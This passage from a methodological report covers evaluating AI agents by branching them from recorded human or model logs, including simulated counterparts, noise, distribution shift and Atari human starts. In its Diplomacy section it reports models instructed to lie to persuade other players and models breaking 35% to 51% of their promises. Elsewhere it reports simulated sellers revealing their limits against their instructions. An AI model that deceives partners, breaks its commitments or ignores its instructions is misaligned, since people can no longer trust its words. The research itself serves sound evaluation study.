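| Small to large model | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small model | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
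| Large to small model | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After early switches, 74% to 77% of branches differed from the log at the first action. Among control branches, 35% did so when the small model had produced the log and 6% when the large model had. Later switches did less damage, perhaps because the new model inherited mostly finished work.

This strict measure requires commands to match character for character, so two ways of listing the same files count as different, and every step after a mismatch counts as invalid. The same rule applies to the control branches, however, and the switched branches did considerably worse in all four comparisons.

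Gonuguntla also tested predictions stitched together from logs. When the small model hands a task to the large one, the predicted result is whatever the large model achieved when it did the whole task alone. These predictions matched the actual outcomes 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. They were wrong about all three switched runs that succeeded, and they included two successes that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right about those last two. The predicted code changes were also almost nothing like the real ones, with an average similarity of 0.11 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

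Five cases are too few to show how often stitched logs mislead. The models solved only 0% to 3% of tasks when working alone, so there were few successes to predict. Switching models changed the outcome of five branches, compared with none of the 359 control branches, but those five came from three tasks. The results about actions rest on much more data, but they cover only one type of work and two models from the same family. The two models ran in different compressed formats, which may partly explain differences between the two directions of switching.

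The logs also came from models. A person and a language model probably differ more than two versions of Qwen do, so an agent that takes over from a person could diverge from the log at least as quickly. But the 3% to 8% figure doesn't transfer to human logs, because it depends on how finely the evaluator distinguishes actions. For example, two programmers will rarely type the same command, whereas any agent that follows the rules will match a chess player who has only one legal move.

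The procedure does carry over, as does the need to generate everything after the branch point anew. Human logs still lack a control branch, but an evaluator can run the agent several times from the same point to measure how much its behavior varies. It is also useful to run a branch in which the evaluator plays the human's recorded move and the agent continues from there, so that the agent finishes both branches. Neither method shows how often the person would have chosen differently on another day.

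### Chance variation between branches

Language models normally choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token. Gonuguntla used temperature 0 throughout, yet 90% to 96% of the small model's control branches departed from its own log, as did about half of the large model's. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token is most likely. One different token can lead to a different command, after which the runs diverge.

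Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, repeating each combination of model, settings and agent software ten times on all 500 tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst repetition, depending on the combination. One model at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text.

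This variation remains even when the prefix is restored perfectly. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) took 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents and replayed each three times up to the point of the mistake. The replayed prefix matched the recording in all 1,608 attempts, but the failures didn't always recur.

A single run of each branch shows very little about which move is better. If the agent's move and the human's move each lead to success about half the time, the standard error of the difference with 16 runs of each is about 18 percentage points, so even a large observed difference could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 200 runs of each. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per failed run to trace how the chance of success changed over the run.

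### Sharing random draws

Evaluators can reduce this noise by giving two branches the same luck. In a dice game, for example, both branches could receive the same rolls. Statisticians call this method *common random numbers*. If A and B are the results of the two branches, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the results rise and fall together. If each result has a standard deviation of 10 and the two are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to about 6, and the evaluator needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

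In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) show how much of the variation between continuations can come from the environment. They ran a trained player seven times from the same saved state in Craftax, a survival game with random events. The best of the seven continuations beat the average by 0.455 points, but by only 0.142 when all seven received the same random events. In the original setup, all seven started with the same action at 85% of the decisions, so the best continuation usually owed more to luck than to a better first choice.

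Reporting an agent's best branch can overstate its ability. When Admoni and colleagues repeatedly kept a promising continuation and resumed from its end, the average score rose from 32.09 to 36.21, although the player hadn't changed.

Two branches with the same seed can still get different random numbers for the same event, because an extra draw in one branch shifts every later draw in that branch. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) discusses this problem in epidemic simulations, where one additional infection can change the draws for everyone who follows. Calculating each random number from a label for the event, such as "White's roll on turn 14", prevents the shift. For a logged dice game, an evaluator can use the same kind of label to look up the recorded rolls, until the agent's game runs longer than the human's.

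The method also works for the random choices inside language models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that giving two models the same random draws leaves each model's own distribution of answers unchanged. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that the benefit shrinks as the branches' histories diverge. Suppose a model would choose evenly between words A and B in one branch, and between B and C in the other. If the program picks the first word on the list when the draw is below one half and the second when it is above, as is typical, the two branches never choose the same word. A better pairing of draws would make them choose B together half the time.

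Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, finds that shared seeds help when the paired results are positively correlated and don't help when they are uncorrelated. Pairing adds noise if good luck for one branch is bad luck for the other. Evaluators can check the correlation in a small trial first. They may be unable to share seeds at all, because companies that host models don't always let users control the random draws.

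### Matching what the human knew

For a fair comparison, the agent should know what the human knew at the branch point, but it can easily learn more. A Werewolf transcript might list the players' secret roles at the top, and a software project might contain the finished fix in a later saved version. Restoring the full state can increase this risk because the state includes things the human never saw. If the opponent's cards are in a file on the restored machine, an agent that can open files might read them.

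Giving the agent everything the human knew is harder. A transcript of *Panda Kill* leaves out gestures and tone of voice, and the evaluator may not know what a player remembered about an opponent from earlier games. An office log may omit a question that two colleagues settled over lunch. If the log contains the human's private information, such as the result of a Seer's check, the evaluator can add it to the prompt. Otherwise, it makes sense to mark the moments that probably depended on missing information and report them separately, because a disagreement between the agent and the human at those moments is weak evidence of the agent's judgment.

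The evaluator also has to decide whether to present the logged moves as the agent's own or explain that the agent is taking over from somebody else. Shen and colleagues give the agent the recorded messages and add nothing, so the original run continues from the agent's point of view. That is natural when the same model made the log, but with a human log either option is possible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which wrong claims from models' own reasoning were attributed, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent might similarly defend a human's weak plan if it thinks the plan is its own.

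In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) tested the effect of history in Ludo, a board game in which players roll a die to race four pieces around a track and can send opponents' pieces back to the start. They constructed 40 positions and presented each one twice with the same board, once with a neutral history and once with a history that described a grudge. In one such history, an opponent had captured the model's piece despite having a safer option.

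Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of the pairs, DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, and the other four models in 0% to 6%. A search program that considered only the board never changed its move. None of these models is current. Jain and Kumar give no confidence intervals, but with 40 pairs, the 95% interval for Qwen-Plus would be about 20% to 48%. They also treated temperature 0 as deterministic, so some of the changes may be noise, which they could have measured by presenting the neutral version twice. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 33% rate, though, because four of the models rarely or never changed their moves.

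Some agents therefore choose differently when given the board without the history. A changed move isn't always a mistake. A player who has just passed up a safe move to attack may well do so again, and a person at the table would take that into account. An evaluator who gives the agent only the board is comparing it with someone who had more information.

### Turning a board or screen into text

A language model usually needs a written version of the position, and the format affects what the model can work out. FEN, the standard one-line notation for a chess position, lists the pieces on each row, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as which castling moves remain available. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that FEN contains no history. PGN, the usual format for complete games, keeps every move, but the reader has to replay them to find where the pieces are. Ordinary prose can explain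 a plan but is often ambiguous about the position.

The way a board is written out can affect how well a model plays. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), three neighboring pawns, written PPP, can become a single token while other squares get one each, which may make it harder for the model to keep track of the columns. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave models the same board in different formats. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better when plain letters replaced chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN, but the format made little difference to Grok 3 Mini. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) also found similar results with FEN and PGN, but its models were trained on the format they used, and an agent taking over from a human log usually has no such training.

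Evaluators must also decide whether to list the legal moves. In *LLM CHESS*, removing the ability to look them up reduced Grok 3 Mini's performance by almost 30%. Jain and Kumar withheld the legal moves in Ludo to test whether models understood the rules. Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves in 39% of positions, but in none of those where the die showed a six and it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board. Counting all its illegal moves as disagreements with a human would make its strategy look poor when it had often failed to work out which moves were possible. Jain and Kumar avoid this by reporting illegal moves separately and calculating preferences only from legal ones.

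A text version made from a web page's code can also miss anything the page draws as a picture, and *WebFovea* (2026) lists drawn controls and dense charts among the causes of its agent's failures. Screenshots include these elements, but the agent can still misread a crowded window. To measure how much the format matters, an evaluator can rerun a sample of branch points in a second format and compare how often the agent's choices change with how often they change between runs in the same format. If switching formats changes many more choices, part of the agent's disagreement with the human probably comes from how the evaluator described the situation.

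## Supplying replies from the other people in the log

A restored state lets the agent offer $700 for the camera, but the log has only the seller's $900 reply to the $800 offer. The evaluator can end the test after the $700 offer, reuse the $900 reply, have a model play the seller, fit a simulated seller to the logged information about the real one, or bring in a live person. All of these can bias the result.

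### Stopping, or reusing the recorded reply

If the evaluation stops after one decision, the evaluator doesn't have to invent any replies, but an unusual opening gets the same score whether it is effective or foolish.

If the test reuses the recorded reply, the seller's response doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent could offer $1 and still get $900 as the reply. This can understate or overstate the agent's performance. If the real seller would have split the difference and settled at $775, reusing the $900 leads to a sale at $800 and understates the agent's saving by $25. But if the real seller would have walked away, the test produces a sale where the negotiation would have failed. Driving simulators that play back recorded traffic have the same problem, because the other cars don't react to the car being tested.

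Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, studied both approaches with question-answering models that are long out of date. In the recorded conversations, one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers from it. The usual test gives a model each recorded question and the human's answers to the earlier ones, so it is a single-step comparison. Another version keeps the recorded questions but puts the model's own answers into the history. For comparison, people held 1,446 live conversations with four models, and annotators judged the answers.

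| Model | Recorded questions, human's earlier answers | Recorded questions, model's earlier answers | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |

The two recorded columns show word overlap with the human's answer, while the live column shows the share of answers that people judged correct, so only the rankings are comparable. In live conversation, BERT and GraphFlow swap ranks, and ExCorD's lead over HAM nearly disappears.

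The swap is weak evidence because the 1.6-point gap is less than two standard errors, even if every question is treated as independent. The swap also seems to depend on questions that can't be answered from the passage, which were more common in live conversation. On answerable questions, GraphFlow beat BERT both live and on the recorded histories.

Using the model's own answers gave the same ranking as live conversation, but in 100 conversations with ExCorD, it made 23% of the recorded questions invalid. For example, one person asked for a band's first song, received a title, and then asked, "How did it fare?" If the model had failed to name the song, "it" had nothing to refer to. For about a sixth of the invalid questions, the correct answer changed. The problem would probably be worse in negotiations, because each offer responds to the last one.

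### Single replies in Diplomacy

Stopping after one reply can still show how an agent negotiates. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players bargain in private and then all submit orders at the same time for their armies and fleets. They compete for 34 supply centers, which determine how many units each player can have. Promises aren't binding, so players must decide whom to trust.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games on the website webDiplomacy. They gave a model the position, the previous orders and the conversation, and had it reply as one player to the partner's last message. They then compared its tactics with those in human messages from the same phases, looking for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport,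 apologizing, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

To check that people could identify these tactics reliably, three of the researchers labeled 128 messages. Their agreement was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, label the rest. On average, it reached moderate agreement with the researchers, better than crowd workers did. Apologies and compliments were easy to identify, but personal thoughts were difficult.

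All eight tactics were positively correlated with the number of supply centers a player gained that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation. Players who write more also use more of every tactic. When Li, Ng and colleagues controlled for message volume, discussing moves and building rapport kept the largest positive associations, while the associations for reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts became negative. These results don't show that any tactic causes success, since a player who is doing well may have more to discuss.

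To compare models with people, the researchers averaged each speaker's use of the eight tactics per sentence and measured the distance between the resulting profiles. Of three small models, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral was closest to the humans. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was farthest from them. It differed most in how much it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than the humans did.

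The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from phases in which players gained supply centers. All three models moved closer to the human profile, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, and the one that started farthest away moved the most. The gaps in reassurance and personal thoughts were harder to close. But those tactics were negatively associated with success after controlling for volume, so closing the gaps might not make the models better negotiators. Li, Ng and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more games, and we can't tell from a single reply how the partner would have reacted to it.

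### A model in every other seat

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) let the other players respond. Their Critical State Analysis protocol replays one phase of a game 30 to 120 times while changing one thing, such as a player's instructions. This uses about one-eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games, and 120 replays can cost less than $10.

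The researchers used the protocol to study persuasion. They constructed the starting position instead of taking it from a human game, and in it all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. A model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to improve its relationships. The researchers told it which method to use, such as reason, a sincere apology, a lie, or an appeal to empathy or fairness, and ran 20 trials of each method with each model that played Turkey. An attempt succeeded if another power changed Turkey's status from "enemy" to anything better.

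Lies and apologies worked markedly more often than the other three methods, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success with any method.

One model, Mistral-Small, played all six other powers, so the finding that lies work better than reason has been shown only for that model. More trials with it would measure its reactions more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether a different model would react the same way, let alone a person. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may differ and leave the question for future work.

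The experiment also measured only the status that Mistral-Small assigned to Turkey, so it doesn't show whether the other powers would have stopped attacking. In a separate analysis, four models broke, on average, 35% to 51% of their promises, which is a reason not to rely on friendly messages.

A counterpart can also change how the agent behaves. Duffy and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but became much more restrained against stronger ones. An evaluator who saw only the games against weak opponents would misjudge how Kimi-K2 negotiates.

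An evaluator can make a counterpart more predictable by separating its decisions from its wording. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the simulator first sets the counterpart's action and price, and a language model then writes only the message. With a seller like this, the evaluator could choose how it responds to a $700 offer and repeat the test under other rules. But the result would still depend on whether real sellers follow similar rules.

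### Test results missing from a patient's record

Sometimes the missing reply is a fact about the world instead of another person's decision. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or a model starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests, and then commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for.

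In early trials, many requests were for details that weren't in the published case. The gatekeeper originally answered "Not Available", but this hinted that the participant was on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable alternative approaches. So the researchers had it invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case, without telling the participant which were invented.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, for problems such as hints, or results from tests the participant hadn't ordered. They flagged eight, and after discussion concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the replies were appropriate, but it doesn't show that the invented results were accurate, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. The gatekeeper also has access to the final diagnosis, so the results it invents may fit that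 diagnosis more neatly than a real patient's would.

Invented results may also affect some participants more than others, because those who order more tests will probably receive more invented results. Physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case and diagnosed 20% correctly, while OpenAI's o3 spent $7,850 and diagnosed 78.6% correctly. It would be useful to report how many invented results each participant received.

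The gatekeeper's task is still easier than simulating a seller. A patient's blood count doesn't depend on how the doctor words the order, whereas a seller may take offense at a low offer.

### Fitting the counterpart to the person in the log

A generic simulated seller may be nothing like the one in the log. The evaluator could give the model playing the seller a description of the real one, such as "a patient seller who settles for $850". But the real seller settled for $850 partly because the human buyer opened at $800, so the description already reflects that offer.

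*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this look-ahead bias and illustrates it with a shopping assistant. Customers buy one product 80% of the time when the assistant recommends it, and another product 20% of the time. The assistant in the log recommended each equally often, so half the customers bought something. Suppose an evaluator labels each customer as a buyer or a non-buyer and trains a simulator on those labels. A new assistant that always recommends the first product should make a sale 80% of the time. In the simulation it makes one only 50% of the time, because the label fixes the outcome before the assistant acts.

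The problem gets worse in longer conversations. At each turn, one can divide the true probability of the user's message by the probability that the simulator gives it. Multiplying these ratios over a whole conversation gives the weight needed to correct the simulation. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the variance of the ratio is at least η at every turn, the variance of the product after T turns is at least

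(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

With η = 0.1, that is about 0.6 after 5 turns and 5.7 after 20, so corrected results from long conversations would be very noisy.

Three proposed remedies are to describe the user only by traits fixed before the conversation, to update the description at each turn using only what has happened so far, and to train the simulator with information about the agent it will face.

In the camera sale, the seller's lowest acceptable price is a trait of the first kind. We know only from the log that it was at most $850, the price the seller accepted. It could have been $840 or $600, so an evaluator could test the $700 offer against sellers with a range of limits instead of a single guess.

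### How closely simulated people match real ones

Live participants give real human reactions, but a stranger playing the seller doesn't own the camera and may not care whether it sells. Hiring people also costs more than running a model, so evaluators often use them on a smaller scale to check simulators.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

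The simulated customers tended to be polite and to give too much information at once. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of the humans'. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on these findings, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

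Training a simulator on real conversations doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which assistants performed substantially worse with simulators trained this way, apparently because the simulated users were more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower agent success with four specialized simulators, but those simulators generally resembled people less than general-purpose models did. The researchers think the agent failed because the simulators couldn't follow complex instructions.

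In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also recruited people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of these differences are probably regression to the mean, because five runs are too few to sort tasks reliably by difficulty.

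The simulations matched some groups better than others. Across difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Whether the other person will walk away matters most for the $700 offer, but customer-service tasks rarely test this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulations were least accurate for the people who decided not to buy.

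Simulated negotiators can also be too accommodating. In *LLM Rationalis?*, several models playing sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. An agent facing such a seller would look like a better bargainer than it is. If the seller also never walked away, very low offers would look safer than they are.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about logged sessions. The study used 351 sessions in which real people had worked with an agent to build things such as websites and games, and six simulators played those people with new agents. Each simulator was tested on whether it ranked nine agents correctly, behaved like the overall population of users, and preserved the individual user's goals, constraints and manner, and none was best at all three.

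The most accurate ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with a ranking based on real users' reactions, so about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order. The simulator with the best overall score had a correlation of only 0.44, with about 10 pairs in the wrong order. In one case, a simulated user called two agents' work "perfect" although one had delivered the requested logo and banner and the other only instructions for generating them.

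### Checks on a simulated counterpart

The easiest check is to change the model that plays the counterpart. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four AI assistants with three simulated users. The simulated users accepted between 49.5% and 80.0% of Claude's proposals, depending on which model played the user, but the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models respond to people's emotions, each of two simulators gave a higher score to the model it was built on. An evaluator should therefore use counterparts from several model families and look separately at cases where a model faces itself. Similar results across counterparts don't show that people would respond the same way, because the simulators may all be too polite.

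A log of human decisions allows a more specific test. The evaluator can give the simulated seller the buyer's actual $800 offer, hide everything after it, and see whether the reply is close to the real seller's $900. A single match or mismatch proves little, since the real seller might have said $880 on another day. But over thousands of negotiations, the simulated sellers should accept, counter and decline about as often as the real ones did after similar offers. A simulator may well fail this test. Seshadri and colleagues cite a study of online shopping in which simulated users' steps differed substantially from those in the logged sessions.

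A simulator that passes with $800 offers may still respond unrealistically to a $700 offer. To check, the evaluator needs other negotiations in which buyers opened at about 70% of the asking price. Without them, the simulated reply is an extrapolation.

The evaluator should also run an $800 branch against the same simulated seller and compare the agent's $700 branch with that, rather than with the logged sale at $850. An overly generous simulated seller will improve both results, though it may improve the $700 result more.

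Evaluators should also check whether their measure of realism can detect a bad simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favor one agent. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected between zero and six of them. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

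Live people can then check a sample of the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks covering each domain and a range of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions change.

The report should also show how the conclusion varies with the simulated counterpart. With the camera prices assumed earlier, $700 is the better opening offer if its chance of a sale is more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the chance at $800. If that ratio is 70%, 80% and 90% with three simulated sellers, $700 is better with all three. If it is 50% with one of them, the evaluator should report that the better offer depends on which model plays the seller.

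## When human states differ from the agent's own

Even with a realistic seller, the result of a branch depends on where the agent takes over. Suppose the agent replaces the buyer after the seller's $900 reply. The human buyer has already talked the seller down by $100, so an agent that accepts gets the camera below the asking price. That result doesn't show whether the agent could have negotiated the discount itself.

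The situations in a human log can differ from those the agent would reach on its own. This difference, called *distribution shift*, can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

An agent may do badly in situations it would never have entered. For example, a chess program that trades queens early may handle wild attacking positions poorly. Such positions are much more common in logs of aggressive players' games than in its own.

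An agent may also do well from a strong position it could not have reached itself. Suppose it wins 90% of games from winning positions and 30% from level ones. If half the logged positions are winning and half are level, it wins 60% of its branches. If its own play leads to winning positions in only one game in ten and level ones in the rest, it wins 36% of the games it plays from the first move.

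### Taking over from a person or starting from the beginning

Both percentages are correct, but they answer different questions. Let d(h) be the share of branch points with history h, and let V(h) be the value of that history with the agent playing on. The average over branches estimates

Σₕ d(h) V(h)

while an agent that does the whole job gets V(h₀), where h₀ is the starting situation. The average over branches is the relevant figure for an agent that will take over from people, such as one that inherits half-finished bug fixes. For an agent that will work alone from the beginning, the evaluator needs V(h₀), and human states are useful mainly for finding weaknesses.

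Even for takeovers, the branch points should resemble real handovers. People often hand over work when they are stuck, but a uniform sample consists mostly of moments when the person was happy to carry on. If the log marks requests for help, branching from those makes sense.

Single-step comparison has the same problem, since the agent never faces the consequences of its own mistakes. In chat logs, a new model also continues from replies that an older model wrote. Reweighting can't add situations that are missing from the log.

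### Human starts in Atari games

Researchers encountered this problem early on with Atari games. Their emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game. An agent that always starts from the same position could learn a fixed sequence of presses without learning to play. To prevent this, researchers usually made the agent wait a short random time before playing, but this changes the starting position very little.

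Nair and colleagues added a harder test called *human starts*. For each game, they sampled 100 starting states from a professional's play. The agent played on from each state until the game ended or the total time, including the human's part, reached 30 minutes. They counted only the points the agent won. They scaled the scores so that 0% is a random player's score and 100% is the professional's. The random player started from the same states as the agent.

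van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reused the test to check whether their agent had memorized action sequences. Later papers continued the practice. The table gives median scores across games for DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of each action from the screen, and for several of its descendants.

| Agent | Games | Ordinary starts | Human starts |
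|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 49 | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 49 | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| DQN | 57 | 79% | 68% |
| Prioritized Double DQN | 57 | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 57 | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 57 | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 57 | 223% | 153% |
| Ape-X | 57 | 434% | 358% |

The first three rows come from van Hasselt and colleagues. The others come from *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN, and *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), which introduced Ape-X. Ape-X is an agent that learns from hundreds of copies of itself playing at once.

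Every agent's median score is lower with human starts than with ordinary ones. *Rainbow* treats the size of the drop as a sign of how much an agent has overfitted to its own trajectories. The rankings also change. Prioritized Double DQN ranks below the dueling and distributional agents with ordinary starts but above both with human starts.

The drop isn't a pure measure of overfitting, however. In the 49-game comparison, agents had 5 minutes with ordinary starts and up to 30 with human starts, and the professional's scores also changed between the tests. The raw scores that Nair and colleagues report for DQN show how much this matters:

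- In Alien, DQN's score fell from 3,069 to 570 while the professional's changed little, so DQN really did play much worse.
- In Beam Rider, DQN's score rose from 6,846 to 8,672, but the professional's rose from 5,775 to 14,961. DQN's normalized score therefore fell from 120% to 57%.
- In Assault, DQN's score hardly changed, but the professional's fell by more than half. DQN's normalized score rose from 246% to 685%.

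Evaluators should publish raw scores alongside normalized ones. Different time limits can't explain Rainbow's drop, because it had up to 30 minutes per episode in both tests.

The medians also don't show the very large drops in some games. Ape-X scored 8,659 in Amidar with ordinary starts and 1,047 with human starts. The professional's scores were about 1,676 and 1,540, so Ape-X went from five times the professional's score to about two-thirds of it. But in Beam Rider, Ape-X scored higher with human starts.

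In *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), training on human examples made agents stronger in some games but didn't reliably narrow the gap between their scores with human starts and with ordinary starts. The agents drew a quarter of each training batch from an expert's games. On 42 games, one agent's median score with human starts was 89% of its median with ordinary starts. The figure was 78% for a deeper version and 84% for Ape-X, which had no human examples.

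Evaluators can also disturb an agent's routine without a human log. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reevaluated Rainbow under guidelines that included sticky actions, and Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human record. The guidelines changed other settings too, so sticky actions may account for only part of the fall. Sticky actions keep the agent fairly close to the states it would reach on its own, so they are a weaker test of whether it can take over from a person.

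### States an agent could reach but doesn't

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the possible states of a game into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent has more than a negligible probability of reaching by its own play. *Off-policy* states are those that some other player could reach from the normal start but this agent doesn't. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no player can reach them from the normal start. A human log contains only reachable states, so an evaluator can't use it to test an agent on unreachable ones without editing the logged states.

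The researchers tested agents on Amidar, a game in which the player moves around a grid, scores by covering each line segment for the first time, and avoids five enemies. They built their own version so they could edit the board. To collect starting states from human play, they had four people play 30 games each. They randomly chose 75 of the action sequences that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took a state from each at every 100th step from 100 to 900.

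They produced other off-policy states by having the agent take over from a different trained agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own game. To create unreachable states, they removed or shifted enemies, added a line segment, filled in some segments, or moved the player's starting position.

For each state, Witty and colleagues recorded the reward the agent then collected and the error in its prediction of that reward. From the normal start, the errors were small and centered on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent consistently overestimated its reward, and it collected the least where it overestimated the most. Filling in segments and moving the player hurt performance most. After these changes, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment.

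The original agent struggled on those boards because they were unfamiliar, not because they were unusually hard. Agents that trained on them collected 77% and 90% of the normal reward, respectively.

Training longer slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with unfamiliar states, while starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled its reward when it started from states humans had reached. Changes to training can therefore reduce this weakness, but an evaluator who tested only from the normal start might never notice it.

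The experiment covers one game and one family of agents. Its human starting states come only from long games, so they leave out players who were about to lose. Language models learn largely from human writing, so human states may be less unfamiliar to them than to a program that learned only from its own games. But they can still take over in the middle of a plan that they don't understand or can't carry out.

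### How small errors compound

An agent can have a high agreement rate on human states and still perform poorly when it acts alone. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, for programs that learn to copy an expert, the bound on the imitator's extra loss grows with the square of the task's length.

To see why, suppose a task has T steps, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator chooses differently from the expert at step t, measured on states the expert reaches. Let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

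1. Until its first error, the imitator does exactly what the expert would have done, so it stays in the expert's states. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that error, the imitator may be in states the expert never visits. The measurements don't cover its behavior there, so the worst case is that every step from t onward costs 1 more than the expert's would. There are T − t + 1 such steps, which is at most T.
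3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives

expected extra loss ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

For a 30-step task with an error rate of 2%, the bound on expected loss is 30² × 0.02 = 18. If each error affected only one step instead of compounding, the bound would be 30 × 0.02 = 0.6.

The imitator's expected loss reaches the full 18 only if all its errors come at the first step, for example with a 60% chance of an error there and none afterward. With an independent 2% chance of an error at every step, it has about a 45% chance of making at least one. Even if the first error ruins everything that follows, the expected loss is then about 7.7.

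The bound is uninformative at most agreement rates, because the extra loss can never exceed T, and T²ε is below T only when ε is below 1/T. In a 30-step task, the agent must agree with the expert more than 96.7% of the time for the bound to be useful. Maia-3 matches about 57% of human chess moves, so the bound can't be used to predict how well it would do over a whole game. The derivation also assumes that every difference from the expert is potentially disastrous, but an agent that isn't trying to copy the human may differ because it has found a better action.

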